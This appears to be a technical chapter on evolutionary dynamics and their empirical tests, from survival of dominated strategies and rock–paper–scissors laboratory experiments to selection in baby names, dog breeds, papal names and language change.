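Instead of imitating others, players may be able to work out what each strategy would earn, including one that nobody is using. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, describe each rule for changing strategy by the rate at which users of one strategy switch to another. A strategy's share then changes by its inflow minus its outflow. The table applies this formula to two strategies, where x is the share of the one with the higher current payoff and s is its payoff advantage.

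| Rule | What a player does when revising | Rate of change of x |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Looks at a random person and copies in proportion to the gain | s x(1 − x) |
| Smith | Considers a random strategy and switches in proportion to the gain | s(1 − x) |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Switches to a strategy in proportion to how far it beats the population average | s(1 − x)² |
| Best response | Takes whatever pays most at the moment | 1 − x |
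| Noisy choice (logit) | Usually takes what pays most, but makes mistakes when payoffs are close | 1/(1 + exp(−λs)) − x |

In the last row, λ measures precision: at λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows they approach best response.

Of the rules in this table, only proportional imitation produces an S-shaped curve when the advantage is constant. Under the other rules, the better strategy gains fastest at the start, since players can adopt it without first meeting someone who uses it. At a share of 1%, Smith's rule moves the share a hundred times as fast as imitation for the same advantage. A strategy that no one uses can also gain players under these rules. Under noisy choice, the better strategy never takes over completely because some players always make mistakes.

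Best response is close to what economists call belief learning, in which players use past play to estimate what their opponents will do and choose accordingly. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* notes that belief learning can lead to the best-response equation, just as proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation.

### A strategy that is always worse can survive

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy has a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. The replicator equation drives such a strategy's share toward zero if the better one is present at the start. The logarithm of the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the better one's changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. If the dominated strategy's payoff is always at least d lower, the ratio shrinks at least as fast as exp(−dt), however the other shares change.

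Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that many other rules lack this property. They start with a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, so the shares keep cycling. They then add a "feeble twin" of scissors, a copy with every payoff lowered by a small amount d. The twin is strictly worse than scissors, but under Smith's rule or the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule it survives from most starting points, and its share repeatedly rises above one sixth.

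Smith's rule shows how this happens. When paper is common, both scissors and the twin earn high payoffs, and some paper players who consider the twin adopt it. Scissors would earn them more, but they compare the twin only with paper. Twin players switch to scissors slowly, because they gain only d. Before they have all switched, the cycle makes paper common again and more players adopt the twin. If the shares settled, the twin would disappear.

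The full theorem shows that for every rule meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives. The shares must respond continuously to payoffs, strategies that pay more must tend to grow, the population can rest only at a Nash equilibrium, and an unused strategy must start to spread if it is the best reply. Pure imitation fails the last two conditions. But a population that almost always imitates and very occasionally tries something new can satisfy all four, so the replicator equation's guarantee that dominated strategies die out depends on players never choosing a strategy directly instead of copying another player.

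Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, show that dominated strategies can also survive under imitation rules that favour rare or common strategies. For example, someone who asks several people what they do and then picks from the answers, counting each strategy once, favours rare strategies.

One objection is that people avoid a strategy once they see that it is always worse than another. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but doubt that players in large, complicated games can always make the comparison. The objection probably holds for most laboratory games, where there are only a few payoffs and players can see them all.

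### Hawk–Dove with one population and with two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested a prediction that depends on who meets whom. Suppose that the players belong to two groups and meet only members of the other group. With x and y as the shares of hawks in the two groups, the replicator equations for the payoffs in this experiment are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(6 − 9y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(6 − 9x)

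A mixture with two thirds hawks in both groups is a rest point. The same mixture would be stable in a single population, but it is unstable with two groups because extra hawks in one make fighting less profitable in the other. Hawks in the second group then become rarer, which makes fighting more profitable in the first. This continues until one group is all hawks and the other all doves.

Oprea and colleagues ran eight sessions with 94 students. A hawk earned nothing against another hawk and 15 against a dove, while a dove earned 3 against a hawk and 9 against another dove. The strategies were given the neutral names A and B. Each session had twenty two-minute periods, in which players could switch strategies at any time and immediately see their earnings change. In half of the periods they played against everyone else, and in the other half only against the other group. Nobody told them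 which arrangement applied.

When all the players formed one population, the share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed near it. If those players were divided arbitrarily into two groups, the gap in hawk play between the groups at the end of a period was about 23 percentage points, close to the 21 points expected by chance. When the same people met only members of the other group, the average gap grew to about 60 points. One or two players in the dovish group and about one in the hawkish group still did not play as predicted. The separation is striking because it left half of the players earning 3 while the others earned 15.

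Continuous play seems to have helped. Oprea and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with 10 to 16 rounds came within one player of the predicted separation in only 14% of cases.

The separation supports a broad family of models, including the replicator equation, in which strategies with higher payoffs gain share. A sharper test is which group becomes the hawks. The replicator equation predicts that it will be the group that starts with more hawks, however small its lead. The broader family gives a firm prediction only when one group starts with more than two thirds hawks and the other with less.

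The software assigned strategies at random at the start of each period, so Oprea and colleagues could compare 58 starts in which one group had more hawks. When one group started above two thirds hawks and the other below, and the same group had had more hawks at the end of the previous period, that group finished with more hawks about 90% of the time. When the start reversed the previous order, each group finished with more hawks about equally often. If both groups started on the same side of two thirds, an initial lead in hawks had no detectable effect, and the groups usually returned to their previous roles. The prediction specific to the replicator equation therefore failed, though with so few starts in each category, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

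Hawk play also jumped at the start of the two-group periods, which Oprea and colleagues interpret as short-lived vendettas. The replicator equation itself predicts a rise from one half towards two thirds, so perhaps vendettas are needed to explain only the part above two thirds.

A rule based on less information can reverse the prediction. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (2025) analyses players who try the strategies a few times and then choose based on the payoffs they happened to get. Their populations often settle at a stable mixture instead of separating. The players in the 2011 experiment had less need to test strategies this way, because the screen showed them the payoffs and their opponents' choices.

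### Cycles in rock–paper–scissors

Experimenters took some time to find the cycles that the theory predicts. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) reported no cycles in *Testing the TASP*, which used versions of rock–paper–scissors with a fourth strategy. They ran twelve sessions of twelve people each, pairing them at random for at least 80 rounds.

The same three economists, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, then moved to continuous time in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013). They ran eleven sessions, in each of which eight people played 25 three-minute periods. Players chose a strategy or a mixture of strategies by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what every choice would currently earn. In the main condition, a player's actual mixture moved towards the clicked point at a speed that would cross the triangle in ten seconds.

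All the games had the same Nash equilibrium, with a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. In the "unstable" game, a loss lowered a player's payoff, relative to a tie, by five times as much as the corresponding win raised it. In the "stable" game, a win raised the payoff by five times as much as the corresponding loss lowered it. A third game was the unstable one with the rules for which move beats which reversed.

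The population cycled in the predicted direction, usually ten or twelve times in three minutes. Reversing which strategy beat which also reversed the direction of the cycles. The cycles were consistently larger in the unstable game than in the stable one. A theory that predicts only the Nash equilibrium would not have predicted the cycles, their direction or their difference in size.

But the size of the cycles contradicts the replicator equation. Under the equation, with these payoffs, a small deviation from equilibrium grows about elevenfold on each circuit in the unstable game and shrinks about elevenfold in the stable game. This holds however fast people imitate, because k changes only the time a circuit takes. After a few circuits, the population should have been swinging between nearly pure strategies in the unstable game and at rest in the stable game. Instead, it kept cycling at a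 moderate size in both. In 22 of 24 blocks of continuous periods, including most blocks of the unstable game, the cycles were smaller in the last period than in the first. In the stable game, the population still stayed about 0.1 away from equilibrium.

Best response predicts that cycles in the unstable game approach a fixed triangle, with an average squared distance of 0.187 from equilibrium. The observed cycles were smaller than that too. Cason and colleagues conclude that noisy best response fits better if its precision is low. They illustrate it with λ at 0.2 and 0.5, both above the value of about 0.18 at which cycles first appear. When the payoffs of two strategies differ by ten points, a player picks the better one with odds of about 7 to 1 at λ = 0.2 and about 150 to 1 at λ = 0.5. This model has an advantage in the comparison because λ can be adjusted to match the size of the cycles,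 while k cannot. It also does not explain why the stable game kept cycling, which Cason and colleagues think may happen because players adjust in steps that are too large.

The replicator equation can predict the speed of change only after k is estimated, and k depends on the laboratory setup. When players' strategy mixtures changed as soon as they clicked, the population could complete more than a dozen cycles in a minute.

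#### Cycles when everyone chooses at once

Cason and colleagues also ran their games in rounds of nine seconds, and found no clear cycles in the stable game. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two errors in the method of counting cycles, searches the whole range of possible shares, and finds significant cycles in all the treatments with rounds. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) also reports persistent cycles among players paired at random each round. Its model of how individuals respond to their last result reproduces the cycles quantitatively without any adjustable parameters.

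In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) divided 360 students into 30 sessions of twelve. Each student played 100 rounds against the other eleven. A loss was worth 0 points, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the session. Equal shares of rock, paper and scissors are the Nash equilibrium in every case, but under the replicator equation they are unstable when a win is worth 1.1 and stable when it is worth 4.

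Hoffman and colleagues counted how many of the twelve players would have to switch to produce four of each choice. If players chose at random, this number would average about 1.9, and 95% of session averages should fall between 1.7 and 2.1. When a win paid 1.1, nine of the ten sessions were above this range. Of the 20 sessions with larger prizes, 19 were inside it and one was below. The result also held in the last 50 rounds alone, so the players in the unstable game were not just slow to learn.

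Stability therefore mattered, as the replicator equation predicts. But sessions looked the same whether a win paid 2 or 4, although the equation gives closed loops for 2 and an inward spiral for 4. Noisy best response agrees better with the data because it makes equal shares stable in both cases. With only twelve players, however, random scatter could hide small loops.

In half the sessions, players saw only their own payoff and the group's average. They were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice if it had earned more than the average than if it had earned less. The share of players making each choice also tended to move in the predicted direction, with rock becoming more common after scissors did. These players could not have been imitating each other, because they never learned what anyone else had chosen. A pattern that resembles the replicator equation is therefore weak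 evidence of copying.

### Imitation against belief learning

Cheung and Friedman (1998), in *A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data*, fitted the replicator equation and belief learning to the same choices. The choices came from 18 sessions with 8 to 16 paid players each, which included more than 100 runs of at least ten rounds. Every game had two strategies and a single equilibrium, in which players mix the two strategies. Belief learning outperformed the replicator equation narrowly when there was one population and by a wide margin when there were two.

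If the comparison favored either model, it favored the replicator equation. Cheung and Friedman knew that individual differences were highly significant, but they left them out of the belief-learning model to give both models the same number of free parameters.

Imitation explains play better in a game where the lowest number that nobody else has chosen wins everything. Mohlin, Östling and Wang explain how people play it with a model in which players copy earlier winning numbers and numbers close to them. They argue that neither belief learning nor standard reinforcement learning can explain this behaviour. The imitation model also explained play in a smaller laboratory version and in three other winner-takes-all games. Most players win nothing in most rounds, so they probably learn very little from their own results, but they can copy the winning number. Because they also choose numbers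 near the winning one, the plain replicator equation would need a mutation term to describe their play.

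## Baby names and dog breeds

The variants here are first names, and a name's fitness is the rate at which parents give it to new babies, relative to how many recent babies already have it. Researchers have to estimate this rate from birth records, whereas experimenters in laboratory games set the payoffs and so know each strategy's fitness in advance. The records may show that no name is fitter than any other, in which case the popularity of names changes only through drift and invention.

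### Fashion as random copying

Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, argued that drift and invention are enough to explain the popularity of baby names. In their model, parents copy the name of a random baby from the previous time step or, with a small probability μ, invent a new one. Some names become very popular under this rule without being better in any way, because a name that becomes more common by chance is more likely to be copied in the next time step.

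The model produces a few very common names and many rare ones, in a distribution close to a power law. Hahn and Bentley found the same pattern among the 1,000 most common boys' and girls' names in the United States in every decade of the twentieth century, although the names kept changing. They also followed 99 boys' names that entered the list in the 1910s. The average share of these names stayed about the same while the differences between them grew, as drift predicts. Hahn and Bentley favoured the model over frequency-dependent selection because it matched these patterns without assuming any preferences.

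Similarly, Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004) reported in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* that random copying explains how popularity was distributed among American dog breeds in each of the previous 50 years, except for some breeds with unusually large changes in popularity.

Drift also predicts how fast a popularity chart changes. In *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) found by simulation that a list of the y most popular variants gains about y√μ new entries per time step, where μ is the fraction of choices that are inventions, regardless of population size. If μ is 1%, a top ten gains one new entry per step and a top forty gains four. When the American album chart grew from 150 to 200 places in 1967, the share of albums dropping out each week stayed at about 5.6%. Turnover among names and dog breeds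 was also roughly proportional to the length of the list.

These comparisons test only the proportionality, because Bentley and colleagues had no separate measurement of μ and worked it out from the turnover itself. They got 6.7% per decade for girls' names and 3.1% for boys'. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, whose best fit had about one invented name per time step in the whole population. With some 15 million American girls born per decade, 6.7% means about a million. (Bentley and colleagues do describe their figure as only a relative measure of innovation.)

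The size of the population is a bigger problem for drift as an explanation. A name given to 1 in 100 American babies goes to about 36,000 a year. If parents copied names at random from the previous year's births, chance would typically change that number by about 190, or half a percent, in one year and by only about 4% over fifty years. But Mildred fell from the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s to outside the top 1,000 by the 1990s. Random copying could cause a change this large only if a very small part of the population set the names for everyone else.

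### Different causes, similar distributions

A good match to the distribution predicted by drift is also weaker evidence for drift than it seems. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) derived the distribution that drift predicts over a long period. The number of names given to k babies falls as k to the power −3/2, so names with ten times as many babies are about 32 times rarer. Above a certain value of k, the number of names falls even faster. In a complete set of Australian baby names, the common names fitted this prediction but the rare ones did not. A simulation in which parents preferred long-established names reproduced the whole distribution. Studying only popular names, as Hahn and Bentley had done, can therefore make selection look like drift.

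Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, concluded that chance plays very little part in how names' popularity changes over time, even though the resulting distribution resembles the one that drift produces. They compare the rise and fall of a name to an infection with delay and memory. The review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes several such challenges to drift, all based on statistics other than those that had seemed to support it.

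### Estimating fitness at each level of popularity

*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used year-to-year changes to estimate how a name's fitness depends on its share. Names suit this purpose because their records are so complete. In *What's in a name?* (2022), a University of Michigan announcement of the study, Newberry says that measuring natural selection would require knowing who in a whole population lived, who died and why.

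In the model, a name with share p multiplies by e to the power s(p) from one year to the next. The probability that a baby receives name i is therefore

πᵢ = xᵢ exp(s(xᵢ)) / [x₁ exp(s(x₁)) + x₂ exp(s(x₂)) + …]

This is the replicator equation for separate generations, with exp(s(xᵢ)) in place of 1 + fᵢ. The denominator is the population average, 1 + m.

The model includes drift by drawing a name independently for each of the year's N babies with these probabilities, so the actual shares scatter around the πᵢ. It includes innovation by giving each baby a name not already in use with probability μ. If s is the same at every share, the model reduces to random copying with invention, so fitting it to the data can distinguish drift alone from drift with selection.

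Newberry and Plotkin assume that the function s is the same for all names, so Sarah and Frances have equal fitness whenever they have equal shares. They estimate the shape of s from the data instead of assuming one. For the names, they divide the range of shares into bands that double in width (1 to 2 babies per 10,000, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 8, etc.) and give each band its own constant value of s. They then use maximum likelihood to find the values that make the recorded counts most probable.

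At the best values of s, the model's expected total over all years of babies with names from each band equals the total in the records. No formula gives these values directly, because each year's denominator contains all the bands. So the program starts with every s at 0 and improves the values step by step until they stop changing.

Shares can show only differences in fitness, so the estimates also need a zero point. If 1% of babies receive a new name each year, existing names lose 1% of their share on average, even without selection. Newberry and Plotkin therefore set zero at the fitness a name needs to keep its share.

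### Rare names grow and common names shrink

The American estimate uses records from the mid-1930s onwards and covers 245 million people whose names had a share of at least 1 in 10,000. Names near 1 in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names above 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. In between, the growth rate fell in an almost straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share. This is *negative frequency dependence*, in which a variant's fitness falls as its share rises, as it does for hawks in Hawk–Dove. (Words can show the opposite pattern, as *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection* (2019) argues.)

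A model with only drift and innovation fits much worse, with p below 0.0001 for the United States. This p-value may exaggerate the certainty, because the test assumes that each year's changes are independent once the shares are known, and a fad that lasts for years breaks that assumption. Newberry and Plotkin found the same pattern in France, the Netherlands and Norway, and in all four countries names went from growth to decline at a frequency between 8 and 32 births per 10,000. This agreement is better evidence than the p-value, because the countries' populations differ by a factor of nearly 70 and the histories of individual names in the United States, France and Norway are only weakly correlated.

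Sampling noise could also produce a pattern like this. A name whose count is low by chance one year will usually recover the next, so rare names could seem to grow when nothing has changed. To measure this effect, Newberry and Plotkin drew artificial yearly samples from a pool of names with fixed shares and ran their method on them. The false growth or decline was at most 0.08% a year for American names above 1 in 10,000, but reached about 0.6% a year in Norway, which has a smaller population. Rarer American names had larger errors, so Newberry and Plotkin did not report results for them. These errors arose partly because the official records leave out any name given to fewer than five babies in a year.

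The effect is well established but weak. Suppose American names grow by 1.4% a year at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and shrink by 1.6% a year at 1 in 100, and the growth rate changes linearly with the logarithm of frequency in between. Growth is then zero at about 9 per 10,000, and a name's logarithmic distance from that level halves about once a century. A name that climbs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 in forty years must grow by about 12% a year, so most of the rise or fall of any particular name must have other causes.

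Newberry and Plotkin split the American records at 1977 and found that rare names grew at about the same rate in both periods, but common names declined faster in the later one.

#### Girls' names and biblical names

Girls' names grew about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly than boys' names at the same level of popularity. Newberry and Plotkin attribute the difference to parents introducing new names at a higher rate for girls, which leaves fewer babies for existing girls' names. The difference does not mean that boys' names were displacing girls' names, since about half of all babies are girls in any year.

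Biblical names had higher fitness than other names at every level of popularity. They made up nearly 40% of the most common names but only 2% of the rarest. A name's fitness therefore depends on the name itself as well as its popularity, contrary to the assumption that all names follow one curve.

This also means that the disadvantage of being a common name is probably larger than the estimated 1.6% a year. Names with an advantage of their own collect in the top bands, where that advantage offsets part of the disadvantage.

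### Booms and busts in dog breeds

Newberry and Plotkin applied the same method to American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005, which cover 153 breeds and more than 50 million dogs. The rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average, while the most common slowly declined. A model with drift alone again fitted the data much worse.

The registrations also show large fads. Herzog's *Forty-two Thousand and One Dalmatians* (2006) describes nine breeds that boomed for an average of 14 years and then declined for about 13. Annual registrations of Irish setters rose from 2,526 in 1961 to 61,549 in 1974, and had fallen to about 3,200 twelve years later.

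Fitness that depends only on share cannot explain these fads. A breed with a share of 1% would have the same fitness whether its popularity was rising or falling. Without drift, one breed could not overtake another, because two breeds with equal shares would have equal fitness, so their shares would stay equal. Yet Rottweilers rose from 25th place in 1983 to second ten years later.

A preference for novelty can produce booms and busts. In Newberry and Plotkin's simulation, each new breed has a constant fitness slightly higher than the previous one's. Mean fitness therefore keeps rising, by about 1% a year in the version that best matches the dog data. A successful new breed gains share until mean fitness exceeds its own, then loses share, like variant B in the first worked example.

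The 1% figure is rough. Newberry and Plotkin give 1.2%, uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, mainly because they do not know how strong drift is among dog owners. The simulation also introduces about 57 new breeds a year, each starting with a single dog, and most disappear almost at once. The Kennel Club's records gained only 84 breeds in eighty years, so the model's new breeds do not correspond closely to real ones.

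A rate of 1% looks too low for the nine breeds that Herzog describes. If mean fitness rises by 1% a year, a breed's advantage shrinks by the same amount each year and reaches zero at the peak. In the 14 years before the peak, the breed's share grows by a factor of exp(0.01 × 14²/2), or about 2.7. On average, annual registrations for the nine breeds rose from about 2,300 to about 47,000, a factor of 20. Total registrations were also growing for much of that time, and Herzog picked the most pronounced fads, but a rate of 3% would still fit these breeds better, since it gives a factor of 19.

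Particular events explain some of the fads. Disney re-released *101 Dalmatians* in 1985, and annual Dalmatian registrations rose from 8,170 to 42,816 over the next eight years, then fell by 97% within a decade. But Herzog notes that most films and advertisements with dogs have little effect. A Chihuahua starred in a famous Taco Bell campaign from 1997 to 2000, and registrations of the breed fell by 43% between 1998 and 2003. Herzog suggests that the Rottweiler's popularity helped cause its decline, because more dogs meant more fatal attacks and more bad publicity. This would be delayed frequency dependence, which can also make a variant overshoot and fall back.

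*The Logic of Fashion Cycles* describes an older theory in which people of low status copy the fashions of people of high status, who then abandon those fashions to set themselves apart. *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* found no sign that behaviour, health or longevity had been important in determining which dog breeds became popular.

### Rarity or novelty

The novelty simulation has no penalty for being common, but when Newberry and Plotkin applied their method to its output, they got a falling curve much like the one from the real dog data. This happens because the simulation's rare breeds include the newest ones, which have the highest fitness, while a breed usually becomes common only after mean fitness has had time to catch up with it. The method finds the average growth rate of variants at each level of popularity, whatever the cause. Newberry and Plotkin call this *effective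 frequency dependence* and warn that they do not believe share alone determines fitness in any of their cases.

The American growth rates likewise show how the popularity of rare and common names changed, but not that parents avoid a name because it is common. Newberry and Plotkin write that a name's value comes mainly from its uniqueness, but their method cannot establish this.

*Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice*, a study of British names, proposes that parents pick rare names for their rarity, until growing exposure makes the names less appealing. It reports that about 4% of the names in two decades of official records appear in only one year, such as Abygayle in 2000.

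But an invented spelling like this is both rare and new, so it cannot show whether its rarity or its newness attracted the parents. The Australian data even suggest a bias against new names. This need not conflict with the American growth rates, because those exclude names below 1 in 10,000 and because a rare name can be old.

The names of popes can help separate the effect of rarity from that of novelty. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, analysed the choices of 265 popes, who used 81 different names. In their model, a pope who reuses a name picks it with a probability proportional to the number of earlier popes who had it, raised to a power β. β is 1 if popes copy at random, higher if they prefer common names, and lower if they prefer rare ones. A growth rate that falls linearly with the logarithm of a name's share follows the same kind of rule, and the American baby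 names correspond to a β of about 0.993 for each year's births.

Lappo and Rosenberg find that for much of papal history, popes either copied earlier names at random or preferred common ones. Values of β between about 1.1 and 1.25 fit the list well in recent centuries. But in the two centuries up to 1256, popes chose rare names more often than random copying predicts. Of the 17 popes from 1046 to 1144, 13 were the second of their name, possibly because they wanted to distance themselves from a period of many Johns and Benedicts. The names they revived were much older. No pope took a completely new name between 914 and 1978, so novelty cannot explain the preference for rare names.

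## Words and grammatical forms

Many times a day, speakers choose between forms with the same meaning, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "sneaked" and "snuck". These competing forms are the variants, and a form's share is the fraction of times people use it instead of a rival.

### What speakers copy

An animal in Taylor and Jonker's model has one strategy for life and passes it to its offspring. A speaker, however, may use both "sneaked" and "snuck", and the choice doesn't affect how many children they have. In *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, Baxter, Blythe and colleagues therefore treat each use of a form as the thing that people copy.

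In their model, every speaker keeps a mental record of how common each form is. When two speakers talk, each produces several forms at random, in proportion to that record. Both then adjust their records slightly towards what the two of them just said. Because each conversation is a small sample, each form's share changes at random even if no speaker prefers one form to another, as the shares of names do when parents copy names at random.

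Speakers may favour a form itself, using it more often than they hear it, or they may favour certain people, giving their speech more weight whatever forms it contains. Someone who says "couch" because it sounds modern favours the form, while someone who says it because an admired cousin does would pick up "sofa" just as readily if the cousin switched. Only favouring the form gives it a fitness advantage of its own, but favouring certain speakers can look the same while those speakers use the new form.

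### Why S-shaped replacement points to the form itself

In 2012 Richard Blythe and the linguist William Croft argued that the two kinds of preference have different effects on how a form's share changes over time. When a new form replaces an old one, its share usually follows an S-shaped curve, and they concluded that this happens only if speakers favour the new form. *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change* (Blythe, 2015) restates the argument for a broad class of models in which each speaker's usage moves part of the way towards what that speaker hears.

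If speakers treat all forms and all people alike, then when two of them talk, one's use of a form rises by as much as the other's falls, and the average doesn't change. This remains true even if some people talk much more than others. Any change in the community must then come from drift, which weakens as the community grows. Linguists have proposed a theory of this kind for the origin of New Zealand English, but Blythe reports that the dialect formed too quickly for drift among so many speakers to explain it.

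Now let some speakers have more influence than others. In the simplest case, a few admired people always use the new form and everyone else moves towards their usage at a rate r:

dx/dt = r(1 − x)

The new form's share grows fastest at the start, when the most people have yet to adopt it. If r is 0.05 per year, the share rises by almost five percentage points in the first year. A longer chain of influence, in which each group copies the one before it, can produce a slow start. But in Blythe and Croft's simulations this happened only when each group was larger than the last by a constant factor, and Blythe knows of no real population with that structure.

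If speakers favour the form itself, the slow start needs no special arrangement. The preference has no effect on the speech of people who use only one form, so growth is slow until enough people use both. With a constant preference s and a well-mixed community, growth follows the replicator equation for two variants, dx/dt = s x(1 − x).

Speakers might also favour whichever form is more common. A new form would then be at a disadvantage until it reached half of all uses, and it is unclear how it would get there. Blythe thinks a more promising explanation is that people might favour forms whose use is increasing. This "momentum" could carry a new form through an S-shaped curve without any link to its sound, its meaning or the people who use it.

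So the argument works by elimination, and at least two explanations remain. The preference itself also needs explaining, since Blythe and Croft found that a majority of speakers must share it. They suggest that people come to associate a form with a group they admire and then favour the form wherever they hear it. The change would then start with a preference for certain speakers and be completed by a preference for the form itself.

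Canadian words for a sofa show how a preference can decide between several forms. Canadians once usually called it a "chesterfield". The oldest people in a survey occasionally said "sofa" or "couch", and their usage alone would have suggested that "sofa" was more likely to replace "chesterfield". Among younger people, "couch" became the usual word. Blythe fits these data with a constant growth rate for each word, using the same formula that Davies and colleagues adapted for coronavirus variants. The survey compared people of different ages at one time, so it shows how usage changed over time only if people keep the vocabulary of their youth.

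### Replacement curves with other shapes

Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, tested how universal the S-shape is with yearly counts from Google's collection of scanned books. They fitted the equation

dx/dt = (a + bx)(1 − x)

Here *b* measures adoption through contact with people who already use the form, and *a* measures constant outside pressure to adopt it, such as a ruling by a language academy. If *a* is zero, this is the replicator equation for two variants with a fitness advantage of *b*. If *b* is zero, it is the equation for the case of a few admired speakers, where adoption starts fast.

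| Change | a (per year) | b (per year) | What the fit implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| German "ß" to "ss" after the 1996 spelling reform | 0.229 | 0 | Half of the remaining uses switch every 3 years |
| Russian names in English, to the ending "-v" | 0 | 0.099 | From 1% to 50% in about 46 years |
| "Spilt" to "spilled" | 0.001 | 0.030 | From 1% to 50% in about a century |

Comparing a with b directly understates the effect of the outside push, because the push acts from the beginning, while people can copy a form only once others use it. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues show that the fraction of adoptions due to the push is (a/b) ln((a + b)/a). This fraction is 69% when a and b are equal, and about 10% for "spilled".

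They also fitted ten English verbs whose past tenses had changed a great deal. Copying dominated in most of them, but "wake" looked more like a response to an outside influence, and the data for "cleave" were inconclusive. When they resampled the data and compared a symmetric S-curve directly with an exponential curve, the better-fitting curve often changed. Their conclusion that some replacements do not follow symmetric S-curves is well supported, but the shape of any one verb's curve is less certain.

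This weakens the claim that language change always follows an S-curve more than it weakens Blythe and Croft's reasoning. The clearest exception is a spelling rule that German schools had to teach, and we would expect a fast start when an authority leads and others follow. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues also count the simplicity of a regular verb as an outside push, because it doesn't depend on how many people use the form. Under the replicator equation, simplicity would instead make each existing use more likely to be copied, raising b. A large b is therefore compatible with speakers favouring the form.

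### The replicator–mutator equation

The outside push lets a form grow from a share of zero, which the replicator equation does not allow. Mishearing and invention do the same. Let Qⱼᵢ be the probability that someone who copies variant j ends up with variant i. The *replicator–mutator equation* is

dxᵢ/dt = x₁f₁Q₁ᵢ + x₂f₂Q₂ᵢ + … − m xᵢ

Each variant j produces copies at the rate xⱼfⱼ, and Qⱼᵢ is the fraction of those copies that are variant i. The sum is the total rate at which new copies of i are produced, including faithful ones, for which j = i. The last term subtracts growth at the mean fitness m, so that the shares add up to one. If all copying is faithful, only xᵢfᵢ − m xᵢ remains, which gives the replicator equation.

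Suppose form A has a fitness of 1.0, form B has a fitness of 1.1, and 1% of the copies of each form turn into the other. B now appears even if nobody used it before, but it never takes over completely. Its share settles at about 90%, where its gain from selection equals its net loss through mutation.

### How accurate learning must be

In 2001 Martin Nowak, Natalia Komarova and Partha Niyogi used the replicator–mutator equation to study when a population can keep a common grammar. In their model, people who understand each other have more children, and the children try to learn their parent's grammar from examples. A child succeeds with probability q and otherwise learns one of the other possible grammars, which counts as a mutation.

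Suppose people with the same grammar always understand each other, and people with different grammars do so with probability c. The fitness of a grammar with share x is then c + (1 − c)x. If there are very many possible grammars, errors scatter so widely that hardly any lead back to the most common one. Its share follows

dx/dt = x [q(c + (1 − c)x) − c − (1 − c)x²]

The first term in the brackets is the rate of successful learning, and the rest is the mean fitness. Setting the brackets to zero gives a quadratic equation for x, which has a solution only if

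q ≥ 2√c / (1 + √c)

For c = 0.5, this means learning must succeed at least 83% of the time. One grammar can hold 77% of the population at 90% accuracy, 60% at 85%, and about 41% just above the threshold. Below the threshold, no grammar stays dominant and the population spreads over all the possible ones. A grammar also needs a large enough initial share, about 13% at 90% accuracy, because speakers of a rare grammar have few people to talk to. Nowak and colleagues argued from the accuracy threshold that children must start with a restricted set of possible grammars, since a larger set makes learning less accurate.

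#### Groups that want to sound different

Kauhanen (2020), in *Replicator–mutator dynamics of linguistic convergence and divergence*, applies the equation to two forms and lets fitness measure a form's social appeal. Within a single group, people want to sound like each other, so a form's fitness equals its share. Let μ be the probability that a copy of either form turns into the other. The more common form then settles at a share of

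½ + √(¼ − μ)

The more common form's share is 89% at a mutation rate of 10% and 72% at 20%. At 25% or more, the group uses both forms equally.

With two groups, people also want to sound unlike the other group. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of a form in the two groups, its fitness in the first group is

f₁ = x₁ + σx₁(1 − x₂)

The first term rewards agreement within the group. The second rewards a form that is common in the group but rare in the other one, and σ is the strength of this effect. When σ is 1, the outcome depends on the mutation rate as follows:

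| Mutation rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 16% | The groups share a favourite form or have opposite favourites, depending on the starting shares |
| About 16% to 29% | The groups have opposite favourites |
| Above about 29% | Both groups use each form half the time |

Within a range of mutation rates, the groups can keep favouring opposite forms but cannot keep favouring the same one. Copying errors push each group towards using both forms equally. When the groups favour opposite forms, their wish to differ helps them resist that push.

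Kauhanen compares the model with Penelope Eckert's study of a Michigan high school in the 1980s. The pupils divided themselves into "jocks", whose social life revolved around the school, and "burnouts", who disliked school. The vowel in "cup" was moving further back in the mouth at the time. Burnouts used the new pronunciation with probability 0.59 and jocks with probability 0.43. Kauhanen estimates a mutation rate of 23% from experiments on how often listeners confuse vowels. At that rate, the model allows the two groups to favour opposite forms.

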